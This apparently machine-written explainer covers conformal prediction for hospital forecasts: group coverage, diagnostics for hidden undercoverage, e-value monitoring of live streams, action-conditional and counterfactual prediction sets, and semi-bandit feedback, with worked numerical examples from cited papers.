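The hospital lists the first nine groups. It includes older emergency patients as a separate group because their stays may be harder to predict than age and emergency status would suggest on their own. The bound for the minority group is loose, but actual errors are usually well below it, and leaving the group out would give it no protection.

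The guarantee would be almost meaningless for the group of 40. Including this group would loosen the other groups' bounds only slightly, but it would suggest a protection that the data can't support. The hospital instead reviews these patients' forecasts by hand and pools several years of records before judging their coverage.

Intensive care gets a second set of intervals with a 98% target, because running out of beds there does more harm than leaving one empty. If POGO runs separately on 600 such patients a year, its guarantee after one year only rules out miss rates above about 7%. The stricter target is still useful, but the hospital shouldn't advertise 98% coverage as proven.

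The hospital can't know when the next epidemic will come, but it can define a group in advance as all patients admitted while an official outbreak alert is in force. Patients admitted before the alert won't be in the group, so if the alert is late, the group's guarantee won't cover the first cases.

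## How can hidden undercoverage be detected?

After a year, the hospital has a coverage guarantee for each of its nine listed groups, but coverage could still be poor for some patients within them. To find any such patients, the hospital can search its log, which holds each patient's record, her prediction set and a coverage bit Z. The bit is 1 if the set contained her true length of stay and 0 otherwise.

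A check is fair only if a patient's outcome had no influence on her own prediction set. With split conformal prediction, this requires a separate batch of test patients. Online methods meet this condition because they output each set before the outcome arrives. The checks below also require a record of whether each patient's set contained her outcome, so missing outcomes are a separate problem.

### Checks by group, set size and region

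In the 1,000-case example, a single threshold of 4 days covered 97.8% of the 900 easy patients and 20% of the 100 hard ones. The table shows the results of common diagnostics for these cases.

| Diagnostic | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Distance between a group's coverage and 1 − α, averaged over groups | 0.39 |
| Weighted coverage gap | The same, with each group weighted by its share of cases | 0.14 |
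| Worst-group coverage | Lowest coverage in any group | 20% |
| Size-stratified coverage | Coverage within each band of set sizes | 90% in the only band |
| Worst-slab coverage | Lowest coverage in any slab of the input space that holds at least a share δ of cases | 20%, if a slab isolates the hard patients |
| Size dependence | Correlation, or another measure of dependence, between the coverage bit and set size | None |

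The first three depend on someone having already listed the hard patients as a group. The weighted gap can also hide undercoverage in small groups. A group with 1% of the patients and zero coverage adds only 0.009 to the gap, while worst-group coverage drops to zero.

Small groups also make the gap look too large. If every group has 25 patients and a true coverage of exactly 90%, the average gap is still about 0.05, because the observed coverage in such small groups varies by chance.

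Size-stratified coverage and size dependence can be computed without a list of groups. They reveal when a method reaches its target coverage by mixing full and empty sets. But in the example, the single threshold makes every interval 8 days wide, so neither metric can distinguish the hard patients from the easy ones.

*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) introduced worst-slab coverage, which searches for a badly covered region. A slab is the set of patients for whom a given weighted sum of measurements lies between two limits. Cauchois and colleagues try 1,000 random sets of weights and, for each, find the limits that give the lowest coverage. This can find combinations of attributes that checks on single attributes miss. In the earlier example, coverage was 80% for black women and white men and 100% for everyone else. Suppose the log codes black patients as 1 and white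 patients as 0, and women as 1 and men as 0. The difference between the two codes is 0 only for black women and white men, so a narrow slab around 0 contains exactly the patients with poor coverage. Slabs are less suited to unordered categories, such as diagnosis codes, or to failures scattered over several small regions.

The worst of many slabs appears undercovered even when the method has conditional coverage, because the search picks out patients whose prediction sets missed by chance. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, therefore split the test data, search for the worst slab in one part, for example 25% of the cases, and measure that slab's coverage in the rest. If the method has conditional coverage, the coverage measured in the rest is on target on average, whichever slab the search chose. They warn that passing this test doesn't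 prove conditional coverage.

### Predicting the coverage bit

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) turn the search into a classification problem. They train a classifier h(x) to predict, from a patient's record x, the chance that her prediction set contains her true label. If coverage is 90% for every record, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 0.9. If one does better on patients it wasn't trained on, conditional coverage fails.

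The improvement over the constant prediction is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). Its value depends on the loss. The two main versions are

L1-ERT(h) = average of sign(h(x) − (1 − α)) × (Z − (1 − α)),

L2-ERT(h) = average of (1 − α − Z)² − (h(x) − Z)².

The L1 version scores each prediction like a bet. If the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, it gains 0.1 for a covered patient and loses 0.9 for a miss. If it predicts coverage below 90%, it loses 0.1 for a covered patient and gains 0.9 for a miss. Either bet has an expected gain of zero when coverage is exactly 90%.

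Suppose the classifier has learned which of the 1,000 patients are hard:

1. It bets on high coverage for the easy patients and gains 880 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.9 = 70.
2. It bets on low coverage for the hard patients and gains 80 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 70.
3. The total gain is 140 over 1,000 patients, so the L1 value is 0.14.

This equals the weighted coverage gap because the classifier separates the two groups. For the L2 version, always predicting 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.090. Predicting 0.978 for easy patients and 0.2 for hard ones reduces the error to 0.036, so the L2 value is the difference, about 0.054. Its square root, 0.23, is a typical coverage error that gives more weight to large failures.

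A classifier's ERT can't exceed the true deviation on average. Let p(x) be the true coverage at record x.

- For L1, the expected gain at x is either p(x) − 0.9 or its negative, depending on the bet. Neither is more than |p(x) − 0.9|.
- For L2, a prediction c has an expected squared error of (c − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x)). The expected gain at x is therefore (0.9 − p(x))² − (h(x) − p(x))², which is at most (0.9 − p(x))².

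Averaging over patients gives a lower bound on the average distance, or squared distance, between true coverage and the target. A poor classifier only weakens the bound. A low ERT may therefore mean that coverage is even or that the classifier failed to find the problem.

The bound holds on average over test samples, so a single sample can exceed it by chance. If coverage is correct everywhere and the hospital tests a classifier on m new patients, the L1 value has a standard deviation of at most 0.3/√m. For 1,000 patients this is about 0.01, so a value of 0.14 is very strong evidence that coverage is wrong somewhere, but a value of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. To use all their data, Braun and colleagues train five classifiers and test each on a different fifth of the cases.

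They also divide ERT into overcoverage and undercoverage. In the example, each contributes 0.07 to the L1 value. The two parts are equal whenever overall coverage is on target, so the division is most useful when overall coverage is off target.

### How much data do the diagnostics need?

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. One method gave every case an interval of the same width. The other used the true distribution and had exactly 90% coverage for every input. The results below are for 1,500 test cases.

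| Diagnostic | Same width for all | Correct everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 0.098 | 0 |
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap, plain or weighted | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-group coverage | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |

Only ERT clearly separated the two methods. The coverage gap was still nearly the same for both with 5,000 cases, and worst-slab coverage remained unreliable with 50,000.

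This comparison puts the older diagnostics at a disadvantage because the groups were clusters of similar cases across all eight features, so each group mixed noisy and quiet cases. A hospital that had grouped cases by the feature that mattered would have seen the problem. Braun and colleagues also attribute the error in worst-slab coverage to the bias from picking the minimum, which the hold-out split of Romano and colleagues is designed to remove.

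The ERT estimate also depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues expressed each classifier's ERT as a percentage of the highest value any classifier reached at any sample size. For L1, the average was 72.7% for the best classifier, 68.9% for LightGBM (a fast method based on decision trees) and 33.7% for clustering, the approach behind the coverage gap. For L2, the averages were 54.0%, 46.4% and 10.5%. L1 is easier to estimate because the classifier only has to identify whether coverage is above or below 90%. Braun and colleagues recommend L1 with LightGBM, which took 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases.

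They then used ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 datasets. The comparison builds on the benchmark in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025). Six of the datasets have a single outcome to predict. The table compares the absolute-error score, which gives everyone an interval of the same width, with a score that divides the error by its estimated spread. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

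| Dataset | L1-ERT, same width | L1-ERT, scaled | Size, same width | Size, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 0.046 | 0.018 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| bank8FM | 0.098 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| cpu-act | 0.096 | 0.037 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| house-8L | 0.058 | 0.022 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| miami | 0.084 | 0.033 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| sulfur | 0.053 | 0.047 | 1.49 | 1.43 |

Scaling reduced the measured deviation on all six datasets and enlarged the sets on only one. With several outcomes, better conditional coverage often came with larger sets. C-PCP, a method from Dheur and colleagues that adapts its set sizes to the estimated distribution at each input, had some of the lowest deviations but also some of the largest sets.

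The ranking of scores can depend on the loss. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, a score based on each label's own probability had an L1 value of 0.007, compared with 0.041 for a score based on cumulative probability. With logarithmic loss, the order reversed, with 0.409 for the first score and 0.191 for the second. Braun and colleagues attribute the reversal to the first score's many empty prediction sets, which logarithmic loss penalises heavily.

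### Conformal Prediction Assessment

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose between conformal methods. Its procedure splits the data in half, builds each method on one half and records the method's coverage bits on the other. A classifier learns to predict these bits, and a further step adjusts its predictions to match observed frequencies. The Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between the predicted coverage and the target. The procedure repeats this over five random splits and selects the method with the lowest average index.

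The index is meant to estimate the same quantity as L1-ERT but isn't a lower bound on it. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% for everyone, and a noisy classifier predicts 87% for half the patients and 93% for the other half. The index is 0.03, although the true deviation is zero. The expected L1-ERT is zero because the deviations the classifier predicts don't appear in the actual coverage. The index is therefore better for ranking methods than for proving that one fails.

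In simulations, Zhou and colleagues ranked nine methods using 2,000 cases and compared the result with the true ranking. The weighted rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 across four settings. The ranking was much less accurate in a nonlinear setting when the classifier was a logistic regression, which can't represent a curved boundary between good and poor coverage. They suggest using at least about 800 cases for standard regression problems.

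In an example with hourly bicycle rentals, the predictions helped locate a failure. Constant-width intervals had overall coverage close to 90%, but their coverage was too low during peak commuting hours. Two methods that adapt the width to the conditions reduced this undercoverage, and the procedure ranked both above the constant-width intervals.

### A failure that the inputs don't reveal

The all-or-nothing rule can pass these input-based checks. When it picks at random which records get the empty set, coverage is 90% for every record, so the true ERT is zero for every loss.

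Size-stratified coverage exposes the rule because it measures coverage separately for the full and empty sets. The hospital could also add set size to the classifier's inputs. The classifier would then predict every bit correctly, which gives an L1 value of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and an L2 value of 0.09. These are the highest possible values when overall coverage is 90%.

For an online method, useful extra inputs include the threshold and the results of recent rounds. If a rule repeats nine full sets and one empty set, the last nine coverage results are enough to predict whether the next set will miss. The hospital should train the classifier on earlier rounds and test it on later ones, since a random split would let it train on rounds that come after those it is tested on.

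### False alarms from searching many groups

A hospital that checks enough groups will find one with low coverage by chance. Suppose it has 20 separate groups of 100 patients, each with true coverage of 90% and independent outcomes. The lowest observed coverage will average about 84%.

Suppose the hospital flags any group with at least 16 misses. A single group would be flagged by chance only 4% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 groups is 56%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each group's rate can be at most 0.25%, which raises the threshold to 20 misses. The higher threshold also makes real undercoverage harder to detect. If one group's true coverage is 85%, the chance of flagging it falls from 43% to 11%.

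Searching all possible slabs is harder still. Cauchois and colleagues bound the error in measured coverage for all slabs at once by a constant times

√((d ln n + t) / (δn)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for d features and n cases. With eight features, δ = 0.1 and t left out, the square root is 0.62 for 1,500 cases and 0.13 for 50,000. The constant is unspecified and the bound is probably loose, but it shows why a low minimum is weak evidence in a moderate sample.

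The hold-out split works for any kind of search. The hospital can use half its log to find the patients with the lowest predicted coverage, write down a rule that describes them, and test that rule on the other half. The test needs no correction for the number of groups searched in the first half, because only one rule is tested on the second. But the split leaves fewer patients for the test.

### Monitoring a live stream

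The simplest live check is coverage over a rolling window, such as the last 200 patients. It can reveal a short crisis that an annual average hides. If coverage is correct and outcomes are independent, the window's coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points and falls below 85% about 1% of the time. But a year of 10,000 patients contains 50 windows that don't overlap, and the chance that at least one falls below 85% is almost 40%. Checking after every patient raises that chance further.

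*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values require a sample size fixed in advance, so repeated checking invalidates them too. The alternative is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong.

A simple version for one group starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate is 20% rather than 10%:

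1. After a miss, multiply the stake by 0.2/0.1 = 2.
2. After a covered case, multiply it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If each patient's chance of a miss is at most 10%, regardless of earlier outcomes, the bet doesn't gain on average. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1 in 20 chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value. This bound holds even if the hospital checks the stake after each patient and stops whenever it likes. In simulations in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test of this likelihood-ratio type had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% over 500 observations, even with aggressive optional stopping.

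Larger failures trigger the alarm sooner. It takes roughly six patients at a miss rate of 80% and roughly 70 at 20%. At 15%, it takes almost 800, because the bet was designed for a larger failure. A hospital that doesn't care about small shortfalls can raise the tolerated miss rate above 10%. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) cites 2022 work by Podkopaev and Ramdas for this kind of monitoring against a risk level set in advance.

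The hospital can monitor 20 groups by averaging their stakes and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20. The false-alarm limit remains 5% even if the groups overlap, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. But if only one group is undercovered, its stake may have to reach nearly 400, which takes about twice as many patients as monitoring that group alone.

Monitoring groups is especially important for online methods, because their updates push overall coverage towards the target even when a group is undercovered. In the earlier cycle of nine easy patients and one hard one, ACI missed every hard patient. The stake for all patients shrinks by about 30% per cycle and never triggers an alarm, while the stake for hard patients doubles with each hard patient and triggers an alarm at the fifth.

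The test can raise an alarm on an online method even when the method's long-run guarantee holds. It assumes a miss probability of at most 10% in every round, which ACI does not guarantee.

*WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed AI systems, uses conformal p-values instead of coverage bits. A conformal p-value is the fraction of scores, among the calibration cases and the new case, that are at least as large as the new case's score. It shows how extreme the score is, while a coverage bit shows only whether the score exceeded the threshold. But scores can change because patients have become easier to predict, so a change in the score distribution doesn't necessarily mean undercoverage.

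A prediction method can also monitor its own miss rate. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a range for the miss rate that is valid at all times at once. In simulations with a 95% target and two abrupt changes in the data, the true running average miss rate stayed below 5% in every run. But the method sometimes did not produce a set, mostly near the start, and its sets were wider than those of three standard methods. The guarantee applies only to the running average over all cases.

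In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), sequential detectors replayed on real forecast streams raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor fires on clean data, along with checks for dependence between observations. In its tests, the automatic response to alarms made results worse, and none of the detection methods it discusses limits the harm from responding to a false alarm. The hospital could therefore have a person review each alarm and confirm the problem on new patients before changing any thresholds.

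## Can coverage hold for each action the system takes?

When a hospital uses prediction sets to choose what to do for each patient, coverage can meet its target overall but miss it for one of the actions. Suppose a model reads tumour scans and outputs a set containing "malignant", "benign" or both. The hospital then uses the set to decide whether to operate, monitor the patient or order more tests. The table gives the value of each action on a scale from 0 to 10.

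| True state | Surgery | Monitoring | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Benign | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The max-min rule chooses the action whose worst outcome within the prediction set is best. If the set contains only "malignant", the hospital operates, and if it contains only "benign", the hospital monitors. If it contains both, the worst outcome is worth 1 for surgery, 0 for monitoring and 6 for tests, so the hospital orders tests. With a 90% target, 1,000 patients might turn out like this:

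| Prediction set | Action | Patients | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Surgery | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Benign | Monitoring | 600 | 550 | 91.7% |
| Both | More tests | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| All | | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Half of the 100 patients who had surgery didn't need it. Surgery was worth 5.5 on average to these patients, so sending them all for tests would have been better. Action-conditional coverage rules this out by requiring 90% coverage among the patients who receive each action.

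### Why the max-min rule is safe only on average

An action's certificate is its value under the worst outcome in the set, which in the example is 10 for surgery, 9 for monitoring and 6 for tests. Whenever the set contains the true outcome, the action is worth at least its certificate, so under marginal coverage the certificate holds for at least 90% of patients on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that if marginal coverage is all the hospital knows about the data and α is below 1/2, no other rule for turning sets into actions has a higher average certificate in the worst case.

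They also proved that a hospital can guarantee at least as much with prediction sets as with any policy that chooses an action a(x) and has a certificate ν(x) valid for 90% of patients. For each patient, the set of all outcomes for which a(x) is worth at least ν(x) contains the true outcome exactly when the certificate is valid. These sets therefore have 90% coverage, and the max-min rule applied to each one guarantees at least ν(x). Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), searches for the sets with the highest average certificate and maintains marginal coverage at any sample size.

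The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider a hospital that wants to minimise its expected loss instead. The best rule then minimises

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. If the loss is 10 minus the value, surgery on a "malignant" set scores 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and tests score 4, so the hospital still operates. If unnecessary surgery had a loss of 100, surgery would score 10 and the hospital would order tests. In an experiment with chest X-rays, Wang and Dobriban made severe mistakes ten times as costly. RAC's losses then rose sharply at larger values of α, while those of their own method stayed stable.

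The penalty assumes that each set has a miss rate of at most α, but in practice the sets have only marginal coverage. In the tumour example, surgery has a miss rate of 50%, so its expected loss is 4.5 rather than 0.9. Tests would be the better choice, with an expected loss of 4.

### The set determines the group

The prediction set determines the action, which in turn determines the group in which the set has to cover. "Patients who have surgery" is therefore not a group like "patients over 80", and the group methods in earlier sections don't directly solve this problem.

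Suppose the hospital adds "benign" to the 60 least certain of the 100 surgery sets, so those 60 patients now get tests. Of the 40 who still have surgery, perhaps 28 have a malignant tumour, so coverage is 70%. The hospital then widens another 20 sets, and 18 of the remaining 20 surgical patients have a malignant tumour. Coverage has reached 90%, but only because the surgical group has shrunk from 100 patients to 20. A threshold calibrated on the original 100 would have been calibrated on a different group from the one that now has surgery.

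### One parameter per action

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, fit the sets and the actions together. Their method, AC-RAC, gives each action a parameter λ(a). For each patient and each coverage level t, it uses the model's estimated probabilities to find the action a that guarantees the highest utility at that level. Only this action competes at level t. The method then picks the level, and with it the action, that has the highest

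guaranteed utility + λ(a) × (t − (1 − α)).

For a patient with an estimated 85% chance of a malignant tumour, surgery is the best action at coverage levels up to 85% because it guarantees a value of 10. Above 85%, surgery guarantees only 1, so tests are best, with a guaranteed value of 6. If λ is zero for tests, surgery scores 10 − 0.05 × λ(surgery) and tests score 6, so the patient has surgery unless λ(surgery) is above 80. A patient with an estimated chance of 60% switches to tests when λ(surgery) reaches about 13. Raising λ(surgery) therefore moves patients with the lowest estimated chance of a malignant tumour out of surgery first.

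The parameters come from a calibration set:

1. Start with every λ(a) at zero.
2. Find the action and prediction set that the current parameters give each calibration patient.
3. Raise λ(a) if coverage among the patients with action a is below target. Lower it, but not below zero, if coverage is above target.
4. Repeat from step 2, since the new parameters may change some patients' actions.

As in the refitting method of Gibbs and colleagues, AC-RAC includes the new patient and repeats the fit for each of her possible answers.

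Zhu and colleagues state that coverage for each action is then at least 1 − α. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, it is at most

1 − α + (number of actions) / ((n + 1) × share of cases that receive the action).

With three actions and 1,000 calibration patients, an action taken for 10% of patients has coverage between 90% and 93%. If the action is taken for only 2% of patients, the upper limit on coverage is above 100%, so the prediction sets for that action could be much wider than necessary.

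The proof has some weak points. It considers the action from the fit with the true answer, but the hospital acts on a final set assembled from several fits, which could lead to a different action. This should be rare with a large calibration set. More seriously, the proof relies on the fitted loss having zero slope at its minimum, as in ordinary quantile regression. Here the loss can jump when a patient's action changes, and the minimum may be at a jump.

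The update steps can also get stuck. In the tumour example, a patient with an estimated chance of 95% stays in the surgery group no matter how large λ(surgery) becomes, because 95% is already above the target. If the model is overconfident about such patients, these steps can't bring surgery's coverage up to 90%.

### Why the correspondence runs one way

Kiyani and colleagues showed that the best policy and the best prediction sets achieve the same average certificate under marginal coverage. For action-conditional coverage, Zhu and colleagues proved only that good sets give a safe policy, so the best safe policy may not come from any prediction sets.

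The earlier construction can fail when coverage must hold for each action. It starts from the best policy and forms the set of outcomes for which that policy's action meets the certificate. The max-min rule may then select another action, b, whose worst outcome in that set is better. Switching to b improves the worst case without lowering marginal coverage, but it also moves the patient into b's group and may push coverage there below target.

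Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialised treatment that is best for a few easy cases and poor for everyone else. A policy chosen freely can reserve the treatment for those cases, but one based on sets may need larger sets for patients near the boundary or have to give them the default treatment.

### Experiments with X-rays and film ratings

The main experiment used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The target was 95% coverage for each of four actions. ChatGPT generated the table of values, so the results illustrate the method rather than clinical practice. The comparison included RAC and a method that maximises expected utility under calibrated forecasts.

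| Action | AC-RAC | RAC | Calibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.9% | 30.9% | 44.5% |
| Antibiotics | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Quarantine | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Additional tests | 91.3% | 68.4% | 53.7% |

AC-RAC cut the rate of critical errors, such as taking no action for a seriously ill patient, from RAC's 3.99% to 0.35%. Its average certificate was slightly lower. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the only method with valid coverage for every action. But in a separate test focused on one rare action, its coverage was 92.7%, which is closer to the target than RAC's 87.1% but still below the level the theorem guarantees.

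AC-RAC sends 91% of patients for more tests, compared with 68% for RAC. This suggests that AC-RAC is much more cautious, although the paper argues that it isn't because its average set contains 3.37 diagnoses instead of 3.25. With the values in this experiment, additional testing is the max-min choice for every set with more than one diagnosis. The other three actions can only follow from a set with a single diagnosis, so with the action shares in the table, RAC's average set could contain at most 3.05 diagnoses, not the reported 3.25. The set sizes and action shares may come from different runs. Either way, much of the reduction in critical errors probably comes from testing more people.

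In the second experiment, the system chose whether to recommend a film to a user. Recommending the film had a utility equal to the user's rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. AC-RAC was the only method whose miss rate stayed at or below the target for both actions, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's. It also made far fewer critical errors.

Not recommending a film is worth 0 whatever its rating, apart from a small term for breaking ties, so a prediction set that misses the true rating does no harm when the system takes that action. Action-conditional coverage is therefore sufficient for the safety of each action, but it can be stricter than necessary.

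### Forecasts that are unbiased for each decision

AC-RAC assumes exchangeable cases. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) handles arbitrary sequences by forecasting the probability of each outcome. The forecasts are unbiased on a list of events, meaning that the average forecast is close to the average outcome over the rounds in which each event occurs. An event can depend on the case and on the forecast itself, so "the forecast leads to surgery" is a valid event.

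This removes the circularity because, before announcing a forecast, the algorithm can compute which action each possible forecast would lead to. MVP did something similar for threshold-calibrated coverage, where the algorithm's own choice of threshold determines the group.

A hospital with three actions needs only three events, one for each action. Full calibration instead treats every distinct forecast as an event, and with ten outcomes and probabilities rounded to the nearest 5%, there are about ten million possible forecasts. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the shorter list. It requires forecasts to be accurate enough for particular decision-makers, rather than accurate for every forecast value.

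Suppose the hospital always takes the action with the highest forecast value. Over the rounds where it chooses surgery, unbiased forecasts give the right average value for surgery and for each alternative. Surgery had the highest forecast value in each of those rounds, so no single alternative would have done better on average over them. In the terms used earlier, the hospital's actions have low swap regret.

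This protects average utility but doesn't give the high-probability guarantee a cautious hospital wants. If the chance of a malignant tumour is 60%, surgery has an expected value of 6.4 and tests have a value of 6. A hospital with perfectly calibrated forecasts would operate, and 40% of those operations would be unnecessary.

Coverage needs finer events. For each outcome y and action a, the event is "y is in the prediction set and the action is a". Suppose the hospital builds each set by adding outcomes until their forecast probabilities sum to at least 90%. Over the rounds with action a,

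coverage = average forecast probability of the whole set − total bias over these events.

If the bias is small, coverage for each action is close to 90% or higher. Replacing the action with the size of the prediction set gives coverage for each set size. Noarov and colleagues were the first to achieve this on adversarial data. Adding demographic groups to the events also gives coverage for each group.

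The guarantee again requires many rounds per event. The bias is of order ln(d|E|T)/√n for an event with n of the T rounds, where d is the number of outcomes and |E| the number of events. With two outcomes, three actions and 400 operations among 10,000 patients, this is 58 percentage points, ignoring constants. The algorithm also requires the true outcome in every round.

### Calibrating on cases that the system would also have selected

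Sometimes the hospital has already decided whom to operate on and wants reliable prediction sets for those patients. The usual sets can miss the true outcome far more often than the nominal rate for them. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data with a nominal miss rate of 1%, where more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only "active" missed the true label.

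Their method, JOMI, provides selection-conditional coverage, which means coverage at the target level given that the system selected the case. For each selected patient:

1. Swap her with one of the calibration patients and run the selection rule again.
2. If the rule selects the calibration patient in her place, add him to a reference set.
3. Repeat this for every calibration patient.
4. Use the scores in the reference set to compute her threshold in the usual way.

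If the hospital operates on the 20 patients with the highest risk scores out of 200, the reference set contains every calibration patient whose score is above the 21st highest of the 200. Almost any selection rule works, provided it doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. If the rule uses the calibration outcomes, the method has to build a reference set for each possible outcome y.

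Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α plus the average of 1/(1 + size of the reference set). With 49 patients in the reference set, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 2 percentage points.

JOMI avoids the circularity by keeping the decision and the prediction set separate. A preliminary set can select patients for surgery, and a second set then describes the uncertainty about them. In the tumour example, the reference patients would be those whose preliminary set also contained only "malignant". Half of them have a benign tumour, so the second set would contain both "benign" and "malignant". This reflects the uncertainty accurately, but the max-min rule would now recommend tests. If the hospital then tests some of the selected patients and operates on the others, the guarantee no longer applies to those who still have surgery.

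The guarantee also doesn't apply to patients whom the rule didn't select. Zhu and colleagues point out that they require coverage for both actions even in the two-action case. A hospital could instead fix its rule for choosing actions on separate data and treat each action as an ordinary group. Mondrian calibration would then give coverage for every action, but the final sets might again not support the action taken.

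### When the action changes the outcome

So far, the outcome being predicted has not depended on what the hospital does, since a tumour is malignant or benign before anyone operates. But when the hospital predicts survival after treatment, each possible treatment has its own outcome, and the hospital sees only the outcome of the treatment it gave.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) builds a separate set C(x, a) for the outcome Y(a) of each action. Giving each of these sets 90% coverage by itself does not guarantee 90% coverage for the action the system takes, because the max-min rule favours actions whose sets look good, and some look good because they wrongly leave out a bad outcome.

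Suppose there are 100 patients and two treatments. The prediction sets for treatment A miss ten patients, and the sets for treatment B miss ten others. If the misses come from overoptimistic sets, the decision rule may pick A for all ten patients whose A sets are wrong, and B for all ten whose B sets are wrong. Coverage of the outcomes that actually occur is then 80%. With five treatments, it could be as low as 50%.

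Zheng and Jin therefore require policy-coupled coverage:

P(Y(π(X)) is in C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where π is the max-min rule applied to these same sets. They prove that the best sets of this kind again match the best policy with a marginal guarantee. Their method splits past records into three parts:

1. It fits a model of the outcome for each action on one part.
2. It uses the second part to choose a policy, and then keeps that policy fixed.
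3. In the third part, it keeps only the patients who happened to receive the action that the policy would have chosen. It calibrates on these patients, giving each a weight of 1 divided by the chance of receiving that action.

The weights correct for how often each action was taken in the past. If doctors operated on only a fifth of similar patients, each matching surgical case gets a weight of 5 to account for the others, whose outcomes under surgery were not observed. The method also gives the chosen action the highest utility cut-off of any action, so that the max-min rule still picks it and the policy doesn't change during calibration.

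The hospital has to know or estimate how likely each past treatment was to be chosen, and every action the new policy recommends must have had some chance of being chosen. Past choices must also have depended only on recorded information. If surgeons avoided operating on patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the weights would be wrong.

Zheng and Jin tested the method on data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom were randomly assigned to receive an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. Coverage stayed close to targets between 80% and 98%, and the average certificate was higher than RAC's. RAC, which does not account for the effect of the action, overcovered in this test but fell slightly short of the target in a simulation with three actions.

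Policy-coupled coverage is still an average over all cases. When the method recommended an email, the prediction set was almost always "visit", so coverage for that action was the share of those customers who would visit. The guarantee can hold even if this share is low, as long as coverage is high enough among customers who get no email. Since the policy is fixed before calibration, calibrating separately on the customers assigned to each action should extend the guarantee to each action, provided enough past cases match.

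## What can be guaranteed when some outcomes are never seen?

The online methods described so far assume that the hospital learns the true answer after every prediction. That is realistic for length of stay, because every stay ends, but other outcomes may stay hidden. Suppose a search tool gives a doctor a set of documents that might answer her question. If the right document is in the set, she clicks on it. If it isn't, she reports that nothing fits, and the system never learns which document she needed. Feedback that reveals the true answer only when the set contains it is called semi-bandit feedback, after the bandit problem, in which a gambler at a row of slot machines sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

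| Feedback | What the system learns | Is the coverage bit known? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The true answer, every time | Always |
| Semi-bandit | The true answer if the set contains it, otherwise only that the set missed | Always |
| Bandit | Whether one guess was right | If the guess was right, and otherwise usually not |
| Selective labels | The true answer for accepted cases, nothing for declined ones | Only for accepted cases |

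With bandit feedback, a wrong guess usually doesn't reveal whether the prediction set contains the true outcome. For example, if the set is "asthma or bronchitis" and a test rules out asthma, the patient may have bronchitis or something outside the set.

### Methods that need only the coverage bit

After each round, GCACI and MVP update their records using only the patient's groups, her coverage bit and the threshold they chose, not the true answer or its score. Given the same random draws, both methods would therefore choose the same thresholds with semi-bandit feedback as with full feedback, and their group guarantees should still hold.

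This is an inference from the update rules. Bastani et al. and Ramalingam et al. both let the learner see the true score after each round, and neither claims a group guarantee for weaker feedback. The inference requires bounded scores that the system can compute for any candidate answer before the outcome arrives. MVP also needs the scores to be spread out, but the system can add the necessary noise before it outputs the set. The scores may change between rounds, since both proofs allow an adversary to choose them. POGO's bets also depend only on coverage bits and group membership, so the same reasoning applies.

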